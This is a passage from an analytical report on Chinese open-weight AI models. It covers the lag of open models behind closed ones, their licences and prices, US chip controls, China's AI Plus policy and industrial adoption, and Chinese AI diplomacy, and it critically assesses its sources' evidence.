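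Moonshot's shortage of computing power fits this argument, but the timing of the wider shift to open models fits less well. Baidu and MiniMax still favoured closed models two years after the first controls and changed course only after R1, whose success explains the timing better. The controls may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek had to train R1 efficiently on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Companies can also choose openness without a chip shortage, as Meta did with Llama, and Chinese government policy had encouraged open collaboration since at least 2015.

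Jin and colleagues looked for a link in data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They counted how often developers "forked" a project, or copied it to their own account, in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they also counted forks of projects unrelated to language models.

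Around these events, weekly forks (copies) per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase is about one extra fork a week for every seven projects.

The main problem is that Jin and colleagues assigned forks to countries by the time of day, not by the developers' locations. They counted forks with an hour of 17 or earlier as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, and forks made during the whole working day in India and most of Europe, or during the morning in New York, would count as Chinese.

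The study's choice of events is also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises chip production in the US. If the study's window covers five weeks on both sides of each event, the weeks after the first event overlap with the weeks before the second. The December 2024 window would also include the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have attracted developers whatever the US did.

The study also found that, after the October 2022 controls, China gained on the US in the number of papers about running AI with less computing power, for example by compressing models or fitting them onto phones. One would expect this from a country short of chips. But the study compares numbers of papers, not their share of each country's AI research, so China would also gain if its AI research were growing faster than America's in every area.

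Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and the data support no stronger claim because they show timing but not cause. The results also measure what developers copy and what researchers study, so they offer little evidence of why a company such as Baidu decided to publish its weights.

### How far behind, and at what price

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured how long before each open model a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

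The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, R1 was 130 and K3 was 95, so the lag hasn't shrunk steadily.

Other estimates are similar, although they use different tests and periods.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
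| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hugging Face's autumn report | Leading open models on AI World's combined ranking | 2–5 months |

These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises their models' scores without making the models more useful. The analysis predates the latest releases, so its exact numbers are probably out of date, but the problem with public tests remains.

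The gap can also change quickly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that when the model appeared in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis ranking, the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Newer closed models are the most likely reason, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

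Open models are usually cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the comparison. The first, second and last rows below come from 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report, and the third uses Willison's figures.

| Open model | Closed model | Result | Open price | Closed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GLM ahead at designing web pages | $4.40 per million output tokens | $50 |
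| GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 69% and 70% of software tasks solved | $3.99 per task | $13.41 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 and 58 on the Intelligence Index | $10 per million output tokens | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | 13% and 63% on a science test | Not given | Not given |

Cost per task is the most useful comparison because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. GLM-5.3 costs about 30% as much per task as Claude Fable 5, for nearly the same result. But not every closed model is expensive. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same token prices as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

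Open models do best at programming and worst at science, where most of those tested scored below 10%. They also trail in professional office work, where Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. By the usual formula, experts would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of direct comparisons.

### Closed flagships and tighter licences

Alibaba has sometimes withheld the weights of its best models. According to BestHub, it offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only as an online service on its own platform. But by September 2026 it had published the weights of its largest Qwen model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The release surprised Brand and Lambert, though they add that the model performed worse than others of its size and came with a custom licence.

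Custom licences have become common among the largest Chinese models in 2026. Many of their conditions affect only companies that sell access to the model.

| Model | Licence | Who needs the developer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Custom | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Companies above a revenue threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
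| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Hosts with over $10 billion in yearly revenue |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | MIT | Nobody |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |

For nearly everyone but the largest hosts, GLM-5.3's licence works much like the MIT licence that Z.ai used up to GLM-5.2. The new licence requires a host with more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. That threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, and Moonshot requires a commercial agreement rather than a review. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the requirement exempts companies that build the model into their own products or only pass requests to someone else's copy.

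It still makes the model less free than its predecessors. Z.ai decides what the review covers, and Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", whose revenue also counts towards the threshold. noze concludes that making any use depend on the developer's discretion is enough to put the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Z.ai also delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was good at cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Strong models may therefore come out later or with more conditions even if their developers can afford to release them.

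Most of these licences target large companies that could earn more from a Chinese model than its developer does. They leave researchers and ordinary businesses free to use the weights. The exception is MiniMax M2.7, which even small companies need written permission to use commercially.

### Prices and chips

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. DeepSeek provided some evidence for this on 16 August 2026, when it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price.

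The price increase may mean that DeepSeek had been charging less than its models cost to run, or that it had more customers than its chips could serve. The MIT licence limits how much DeepSeek can raise prices, because other hosts can sell the same model for less. The increase doesn't seem to have driven customers away. A newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, was the most used on OpenRouter in November. Moonshot, by contrast, charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3.

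Access to chips could become a bigger problem than prices. Chinese companies have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

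Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). By Raschka's method, six more months without a new model would add about six months to Moonshot's lag before the next release.

The effect of a worse shortage on openness is harder to predict. Moonshot would need outside hosts even more, which is a reason to keep publishing weights. But each model would take up a larger share of its computing power, so Moonshot would have more reason to charge for it.

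### New releases on both sides

American companies have started to compete again with large open models. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. 腾讯科技 reports that in five of those months no original American open model reached 130 billion. In the other two, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 952 billion. Amazon released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model, on 1 December. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind the leading closed models, a lag about three months longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

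American companies are also offering easier terms. Google and Meta have switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, while Moonshot and Z.ai have tightened their licences. A cloud company that doesn't want to negotiate with Moonshot can use a somewhat weaker American model without owing its developer anything.

Nvidia may be the hardest competitor to outlast. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 repositories in those seven months, more than any other American organisation, and optimised many of the models for their own chips. Nvidia can treat a free model as advertising for its hardware, much as Alibaba uses Qwen to sell cloud services, but Moonshot has no comparable business to pay for its models.

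For a while in 2026, Chinese developers seemed to be falling behind. 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that from late July they launched only fast, cheap models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. Some critics saw this as proof that Chinese companies had relied on the output of American models to train their own. Chinese companies did publish the weights of large models in this period, including GLM-5.3, but the gap to the best closed model on the Intelligence Index had grown to 12 points.

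K3.1 Pro cut that gap to three points in late October. Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face by the date it had promised, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This was good evidence that a Chinese start-up could still build a model close to the frontier and was still willing to release it. But the US rule on remote access to chips took effect 15 days later, so this doesn't show whether Moonshot will manage to do the same under the new restrictions.

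## What part do open models play in AI Plus?

Open models give Chinese companies, hospitals and government offices a cheap way to start using AI. This suits the aim of AI Plus, the government's programme for spreading the technology. But the programme's main texts support open source only in general terms, and official adoption figures don't separate open models from closed ones. Open models have probably sped up adoption in China, though nobody has measured by how much.

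### Targets and slogans

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out AI Plus in August 2025 in a policy document addressed to every ministry and provincial government. The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The council wants "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

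These targets are vaguer than they look. Smart devices include cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, and the Chinese text adds "and other applications". The council doesn't explain whether the 70% refers to people, households, companies or devices. China could get much closer to 70% as people replace their phones, whether the new phones use open or closed models.

Open source has its own item in the document. The State Council promises to support open-source communities, bring models, tools and datasets together, and develop projects with international influence. The most specific measure encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff achievements. The item includes no budget, deadline or numerical target.

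Three later documents build on this one. MIIT and seven other government bodies issued the first, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated. The others are the government work report of March 2026 and the outline in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030.

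| Document | Countable AI targets | On open source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Support communities and reward contributions |
| AI + Manufacturing opinions, January 2026 | By 2027, three to five general models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses | A "globally leading" ecosystem by 2027 |
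| Work report, March 2026 | None in the passage on AI Plus | Support communities and "build a vibrant open-source ecosystem" |
| Five-Year Plan outline, March 2026 | None in the chapter on AI Plus | Build an open-source system and improve how it operates |

The manufacturing targets are the closest to real commitments, but they don't require any of the general models to be open. In 2027, officials can check whether 1,000 industrial agents exist, although someone has to decide which ones are "high-level" enough to count. Officials could declare the ecosystem "globally leading" on almost any evidence, including a download ranking.

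The work report also attaches money to some plans and not others. In it, the Chinese government sets aside 200 billion yuan from special treasury bonds for large-scale equipment upgrades, which may include AI in factories, but gives no figure in the sentence on open source.

The Five-Year Plan's main sentence on open source doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to operating systems and industrial software. Other parts of the plan may help open models more. The government intends to cut the cost of computing for small firms, partly by buying computing services and supporting the rental of computing power, and to coordinate work on models, chips, cloud services and applications. These measures would also help closed models.

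### From a free model to a production line

A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records could pay a company that runs a closed model, but then the records would leave the hospital. Training a model from scratch would cost far more than most hospitals could afford. An open model's weights are usually free, and the hospital can keep the records on its own servers and train the model further on its own notes.

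The hospital still has to pay for computers, engineers, clean data and staff to check the results. For a narrow task, though, a small model may be enough, and it costs less to adapt and run. Luong gives the example of factory product inspection, where a small image model trained on pictures from the production line can run on a nearby computer.

BOE, a large Chinese maker of display panels, is one of the better-documented industrial cases. Jiang Xingqun, a senior vice-president, told People's Daily in November 2026 that BOE built its own model, Blue Whale, by adding its manufacturing knowledge and production-line data to a Chinese open model. Blue Whale covers product design, manufacturing and quality control, and BOE has introduced several AI applications in its factories.

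The newspaper also described a BOE production line at night, where an AI system spots a microscopic defect in a panel, works out how to repair it and directs the equipment to make the repair. Unlike an office chatbot, the system acts on the product, and it does so without waiting for an inspector.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the open model. The article doesn't include the base model's name, defect rates before and after, or a direct statement that Blue Whale controls the repairs. Display makers were already using cameras and image-recognition software to find defects before large language models existed. The open model may have saved BOE a great deal of training, or it may mainly help engineers search documents while older software inspects the panels.

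Luong describes a case with better numbers, in which a factory in Guangdong used high-definition cameras on a 5G network and AI to improve its quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. But Luong doesn't say that the factory used an open model, so this is evidence for industrial AI in general.

Other examples in the Chinese press have an even weaker link to open models. In an article about open models, 人民日报 included a developer who took 25 minutes to build a demo that puts cartoon images on cars, using a platform that writes software from plain-language descriptions. The developer sold the idea for 8,000 yuan. The newspaper doesn't state that the platform uses an open model.

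### Communities, subsidies and chips

The state supports open models most directly through the organisations that host and develop them. According to Tao Qing, who heads MIIT's industry monitoring bureau, a national open-source foundation has accepted more than 50 projects for incubation, and a state-level AI community has more than 11 million users and hosts more than 70,000 models (Chen and He [陈 and 贺], 2026).

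The state-level community is less than half the size of ModelScope, if the two define users and models in similar ways. Neither platform's figures measure how often people use the models. But the comparison suggests that state-backed hosting adds to a system companies built, and that Chinese developers don't depend on state hosting.

Cities provide more of the money. Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province have policies specifically for open source, according to Chen and He, and Luong writes that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Many of the larger subsidies are for AI in general, however:

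- In July 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offered up to 20 million yuan for work on industrial models, agents and related software. The clause doesn't require the models to be open. A separate offer of the same size, for platforms that prepare industrial data, does include open-source tools.
- Chongqing's industrial subsidy rules of February 2026 cover up to 10% of what a company invests in a "future factory", to a maximum of 5 million yuan. A company would have to invest 50 million yuan to receive the full amount.

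Some subsidies may favour closed models. Luong reports that the government helps users pay for API access to models and buys licences for trained models. A company that downloads free weights has no licence fee to recover, though it might use the API subsidy if a hosting company runs the model for it.

Cheap electricity helps both kinds. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, often for data centres with Chinese chips. But data centres in those regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity, so a shortage of cheap computing can't be the only thing holding back adoption. Some of that capacity may be too slow or too far from users for the companies that need it.

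Open weights have a more specific advantage for Chinese chipmakers. They can download an open model, find out why it runs slowly on their chips and adapt their own software without the developer's help, which they would need with a closed model. As more popular models run well on Chinese chips, factories and government offices have less reason to buy from Nvidia.

Meituan, a food delivery company that also develops AI, went further in June 2026, when it released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware, according to People's Daily. Cai Xunliang, who leads Meituan's model team, said that its engineers had to get consistent results from the chips and use more of their capacity. In November, Meituan followed with LongCat-2.5, which the newspaper presents as faster and cheaper to run. Meituan's work shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips is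 possible, but not that it costs as little as training on Nvidia's.

### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong's *Two Loops* links open models to AI Plus by arguing that Chinese AI benefits from two cycles that strengthen each other, one among software developers and the other in the physical economy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published the staff paper without necessarily endorsing its views.

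In the first loop, a company releases a model, other developers adapt it, and their work helps improve the next generation of models. Better models then attract more developers. The download and derivative counts are good evidence for the early steps. Luong also describes Tarsier2-Recap-7b, a video-captioning model that ByteDance made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It topped Luong's list of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for a month in late 2025, so a rival's adaptation can become very popular.

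There is less evidence for the last step of the first loop. ByteDance's success doesn't show that Alibaba learned anything useful for the next Qwen. Shared methods are a better example. DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise large "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing power by using only some of their parameters for each token, and leading developers now use this design as standard. But they learned it largely from published research, which can spread even if a model's weights aren't released.

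In the second loop, a manufacturer adapts an open model for use in factories, warehouses or robots. Using the model generates data that nobody could collect from the internet, and the manufacturer uses that data to improve the model, which can then take on harder tasks. In Luong's account, small models connect the two loops because developers can adapt them cheaply and factories can run them without the most advanced chips. US export controls mainly target the training of the largest models, and would therefore do little to stop the second loop.

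Chinese officials have adopted much the same idea as policy. In 2026 MIIT and the National Data Administration began a programme for 20 manufacturing industries whose name translates roughly as "model-data resonance". According to the news site Huanqiu, it aims to create a cycle in which industry models support applications, applications produce data, and the data improve the models. The programme shows that officials want such a cycle, but not that one is already running.

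Luong's evidence for the second loop is mostly that China has what the loop needs: a huge manufacturing base, 5G networks, connected machines, open robotics datasets and government support. China also lets companies record some data as assets on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect and organise it. The Guangdong factory shows that deployment can save money, but not that data from the factory improved a later model. Luong often writes that the advantage "could" or "may" build up.

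Improving one company's model also does not necessarily improve China's models in general. BOE can train Blue Whale on data from its production lines, but it has little reason to give those data to Alibaba or a competing display maker. If every manufacturer keeps its data, the country has many small loops instead of one large one. Luong acknowledges part of this problem. China's data security law limits the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

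The argument also depends more on China's factories than on its open models. A German carmaker can download the same Qwen model, adapt it to its own production line and collect data in the same way. Open weights lower the cost for both countries. If Luong is right, China's advantage is that it has more factories in which to use the models and a government that pays companies to use them.

Even Chinese researchers don't think the full version of this system exists yet. *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), a report on industrial AI from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, predicts that factories will combine AI models, agents and digital twins (detailed simulations of equipment) within three to five years. The second loop is therefore a reasonable forecast supported by some early examples. The evidence for the first loop is much stronger, at least for the spread of models.

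### What the adoption figures measure

The minister, Li Lecheng, said that over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, but published reports of the remarks didn't define "use". A company might qualify because AI controls its furnaces, because its sales staff draft emails with a chatbot, or because it has used image-recognition software for ten years. The figure therefore can't show how much manufacturers use AI in production.

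Another, much higher official figure is for digital upgrades, which 89.6% of major industrial firms had carried out by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026), which cites CAICT. A factory can digitise without using AI, by adding sensors or moving its records to new software. If this figure and Li's 30% cover roughly the same firms, only about a third of the digitised firms were using AI.

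The 30% is a share of manufacturers, while the 70% target for 2027 covers devices, agents and other applications across the whole economy, so the 30% doesn't measure progress towards the target. Luong reports that Microsoft estimated the share of people using AI in the second half of 2025 at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States, though its data for China were less complete.

Local targets could make the numbers even harder to compare. Chongqing's AI Plus plan sets a goal of more than 70% for 2026, a year ahead of the national goal, and more than 80% for 2027. When officials compete to reach a loosely defined target early, they have an incentive to count generously. The city's plan for 2026 to 2030 at least lists 2025 baselines beside its goals, which the State Council's document doesn't.

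None of these figures shows that open models caused adoption to rise. Official counts of daily token use grew from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in late 2025, but they include closed models such as those behind Doubao. Over the same period, prices fell, models improved and governments offered subsidies. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which models companies run and what they would have used without open models.

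The best evidence of an effect comes from technology companies. Hugging Face reports that Xiaohongshu, Bilibili, Xiaomi and Meituan, which had focused on applications, began to train and release their own models after open source made strong reasoning models cheap. The timing is consistent with an effect, and these companies had the engineers to take advantage of R1 quickly. It is hard to generalize from them to a mid-sized factory that makes pumps or furniture, where the lack of engineers may matter more than the price of a model.

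### Did the state lead the turn to open models?

The state promoted open-source software long before it promoted open-weight models. In the early 2000s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences started Red Flag Linux, a government-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows. The government's 2017 AI plan encouraged open platforms. In 2020, technology companies and state-affiliated bodies founded the OpenAtom Foundation to support open-source projects. *China Electronics News* notes that open source also appeared in the previous Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021.

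Luong treats this history as the basis for a state-directed strategy and points out that the number of Chinese open models rose along with official support. Epoch AI counted 32 in 2022 and 337 in 2025. But the growth also followed the release of ChatGPT, after which companies everywhere started building models. The American total, which started much higher, nearly tripled over the same period without a comparable programme.

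Hugging Face calls the Chinese ecosystem "organic" and says the release of R1 set it in motion. It credits the state with the data centres and computing networks that China had built since 2017, which companies could then use. Hugging Face hosts the developers' models, so it has an interest in the view that they chose openness themselves, just as a commission on security relations with China has reason to look for a state strategy. Still, the order of events favours Hugging Face's account of the companies' decisions.

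Baidu is the clearest example of a company that adopted open source because of DeepSeek's R1 rather than national policy. Its chief executive had openly argued against open source while national policy encouraged it. Most of the major companies had also adopted open source by the time the State Council published its AI Plus document, seven months after R1's release.

The state then turned a commercial trend into national policy. In the summer of 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum that Chinese innovation was open and open-source, and the open-source clauses in AI Plus, the work report and the Five-Year Plan followed. Official support probably makes it safer for companies to release open models, because a release now counts as contributing to a national goal. It may also make banks, hospitals and state-owned companies more willing to use the models.

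That support has limits. In September 2025, China's internet regulator stressed the risks of open-source models in a framework for AI standards, so officials could still restrict releases they consider dangerous. The AI Plus clauses also do not require any company to publish its weights, so Alibaba could keep Qwen 3.6-Plus closed in 2026 without breaking any of the programme's commitments.

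## What part do open models play in China's foreign policy?

China presents its open models as proof that it shares AI with poorer countries, while American companies keep their best models closed. Developers abroad build on Chinese models, including a team that Singapore's government funds. There is much less evidence that downloads have led to sales, influence over technical standards or diplomatic support for China. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could limit what companies release.

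### The public-good argument

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) set out the official case for open models in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The ministry calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and wants countries to build open-source communities together. If countries share basic resources, each can build on what others have made instead of paying to develop it again. The lower cost of entry matters most in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). However, the plan promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

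Economists call something a "public good" if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Published model weights come close, because a copy in Nairobi takes nothing away from a copy in Hangzhou and a permissive licence lets anyone use them. But running the model requires chips and electricity, which are scarce and cost money.

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, made a more political version of the argument during the parliamentary session of March 2026. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), he said that the race between China and the United States mattered less than which country could contribute more to the world through AI. He thought China's open approach made it best placed to do this, and that the Global South would benefit.

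This fits Wang's view of open weights as a gift of the computing power and electricity used to train them. But Meta and Google also publish weights, so by that reasoning they are contributing to the world too.

State media use download figures to support the same case. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua feature, lists Hugging Face's 41% and the total of 10 billion downloads as "tangible results" of Chinese openness. It contrasts them with a Western "oligopoly" of closed models. But a worldwide total doesn't measure whether poorer countries are benefiting.

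### What China has promised other countries

President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said China would always provide international public goods related to AI. Xi's new commitments for the next five years were more conventional aid:

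- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars, or about 1,000 a year
- AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

None of these commits a Chinese company to publishing a model. China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation the same day. As described in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan contains no such commitment either. It covers eight areas, from data and computing power to training. It encourages countries to build open-source communities together and to cooperate under AI Plus, which China had already extended abroad through an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative.

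The most ambitious project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same session, lawmakers removed Li Lecheng as industry minister, eight months after he made the download claim. China was the first member to ratify, and on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesperson said work to set up the organisation was continuing, Yicai reported. WAICO has members and a headquarters city but hasn't yet had time to achieve much.

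SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 of WAICO's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. WAICO will focus on training, on supporting the United Nations, and on matching countries that need AI with suppliers, which includes joint open-source work.

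In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects WAICO to appeal to countries that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in making. But China's earlier attempts to set up organisations to govern technology haven't been very successful, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of members before calling this one different.

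Open models may earn China goodwill, but they give it little leverage in recruiting members, because non-members can download the same files. Singapore, for example, isn't on SESEC's list, yet its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

### How a download could become influence

Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, says China hopes foreign adoption of its models will create overseas markets for its technology (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). In theory, developers get used to one family of models and build products on it, and their employers then buy Chinese cloud services or chips to run those products. If this happens in enough countries, Chinese companies' practices become the standard.

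Qwen's share of new derivatives is good evidence that developers choose the family, and Singapore's Sea-Lion shows that they use it for real products. Guangming Online's article also says Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. An announcement is weaker evidence than a working product, and the article doesn't report what happened next.

The clearest examples may show earlier infrastructure sales helping the models spread, rather than free models leading to sales. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Zheng that China has an advantage in developing countries because its models are cheap and companies such as Huawei have already built much of the digital infrastructure there. Computer Weekly reports that the Indonesian technology company GoTo moved half its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, which prepared the way for AI projects,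 but nothing in the account suggests that a free Qwen model led to the sale.

Chinese influence over standards is still mostly an aim. In the 2025 action plan, the foreign ministry backed work through existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and Xi called for countries to coordinate their technical standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will get its members to adopt Chinese-led standards. Downloading a Chinese model doesn't force anyone to adopt them, since people can get Qwen from an American platform and run it with American software on Nvidia chips.

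### Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is the best-known evidence that Chinese AI is spreading in poorer countries. It estimates that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek's market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Republic World (2026) reports that the study put DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger at between 11% and 14%.

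Microsoft attributed this to DeepSeek's open licence, its free chatbot and its promotion in Africa with partners such as Huawei. Users didn't need a credit card, and in countries such as Cuba they had few American services to choose from. Microsoft concluded that open-source AI can be a "geopolitical instrument" that extends Chinese influence. Microsoft sells competing AI services, so it isn't a neutral observer.

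The study doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated DeepSeek's market share. For AI use in general, it refers to Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They started with Windows users who let Microsoft collect diagnostic data, and looked for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They then scaled the result up to the whole working-age population:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

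The last factor comes from the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. The researchers also subtract the estimated number of people who use AI on both kinds of device, to avoid counting them twice.

If Microsoft used the same records for DeepSeek, its figures measure visits to a chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's own servers. They don't include hospitals or start-ups that download the model and run it themselves. The chatbot would still be free if DeepSeek kept its weights private. The study is therefore better evidence for the appeal of a free service than for the effects of open weights.

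The method also measures phone use poorly, because Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers and general web traffic can't show which chatbot people use on their phones. This matters because DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando (2026).

Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Their list of services also leaves out ByteDance's popular Doubao. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, the 89% share it gives DeepSeek in China is far too high. Of the four African countries, only Zimbabwe had enough data for its own estimate of AI use. Ethiopia and Uganda share a figure for East Africa, and Niger's figure is also regional.

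Even if the market shares are right, they are shares of a small number of users. Multiplying them by Misra and colleagues' estimates of AI use gives a rough idea of how many people use DeepSeek.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | Working-age people using any AI, mid-2025 | Implied share using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Niger | 11–14% | 8.7% | 1.0–1.2% |
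| Zimbabwe | 11–14% | 7.0% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Ethiopia | 11–14% | 6.4% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Uganda | 11–14% | 6.4% | 0.7–0.9% |

If market share means the share of AI users, and use didn't change much during the year, only about one working-age person in 100 in these African countries uses DeepSeek.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has also kept growing. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). That gap of 12.1 percentage points was up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. Free Chinese models haven't closed it, though it might have grown even faster without them.

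Microsoft blames a lack of electricity, internet access and digital skills. Misra and colleagues found that 12% of working-age people in Zambia used AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access. Small open models could help a little because they can run offline once downloaded, but they still need a computer and a power supply.

### Sea-Lion: a Singaporean model with several parents

Sea-Lion, short for Southeast Asian Languages In One Network, is a family of models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. Most large models learn mainly from English text, and AI Singapore wanted ones that handled the region's languages and cultures better, so it adapted other developers' open models. The paper *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, which used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

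For the fourth generation, AI Singapore again started with an American model. It chose Gemma 3 27B because it could process images and text, handle long documents, understand many languages and call other software, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Google Cloud also provided computing infrastructure and helped with training.

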